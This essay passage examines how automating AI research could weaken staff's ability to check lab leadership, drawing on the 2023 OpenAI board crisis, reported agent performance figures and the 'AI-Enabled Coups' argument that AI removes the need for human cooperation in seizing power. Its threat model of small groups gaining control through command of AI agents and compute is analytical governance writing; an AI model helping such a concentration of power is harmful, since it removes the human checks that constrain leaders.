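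Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published the same month, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress.

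OpenAI's own figures are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. After a mass resignation, a small remaining crew could probably supervise existing work more easily than in 2023, but building a better model without the people who left would be much harder.

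The number of employees who stayed would matter less as AI agents improved. About 25 people did not sign the 2023 letter. If each could have directed agents that did the work of 20 employees, together they could have replaced 500 people, or about 65% of the staff. The directors might then have kept Shear in charge and waited. This is only an illustration. Some of the 25 wanted the directors gone, and few of them can have known every part of the company. But it shows how automation could weaken a resignation threat long before it made all employees unnecessary.

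Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize political power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, any of whom might refuse. If AI can do their work, a small group no longer needs their consent. The same would be true of a company's leaders, because staff can stop a project only if it needs them.

That point has not arrived. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Automation could also help employees who leave, because a small team with good agents and enough computing power might rebuild faster. But they would need someone to supply both, and their old employer could cut off their access to its systems as soon as they resigned.

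OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, staff could do less to protect a chief executive from the board or to restrain one they opposed. Whoever controlled access to the AI agents and the computers they run on would have the advantage. That is more likely to be the chief executive than a part-time board, so directors who wanted to dismiss the chief executive would need to secure that access before they voted.
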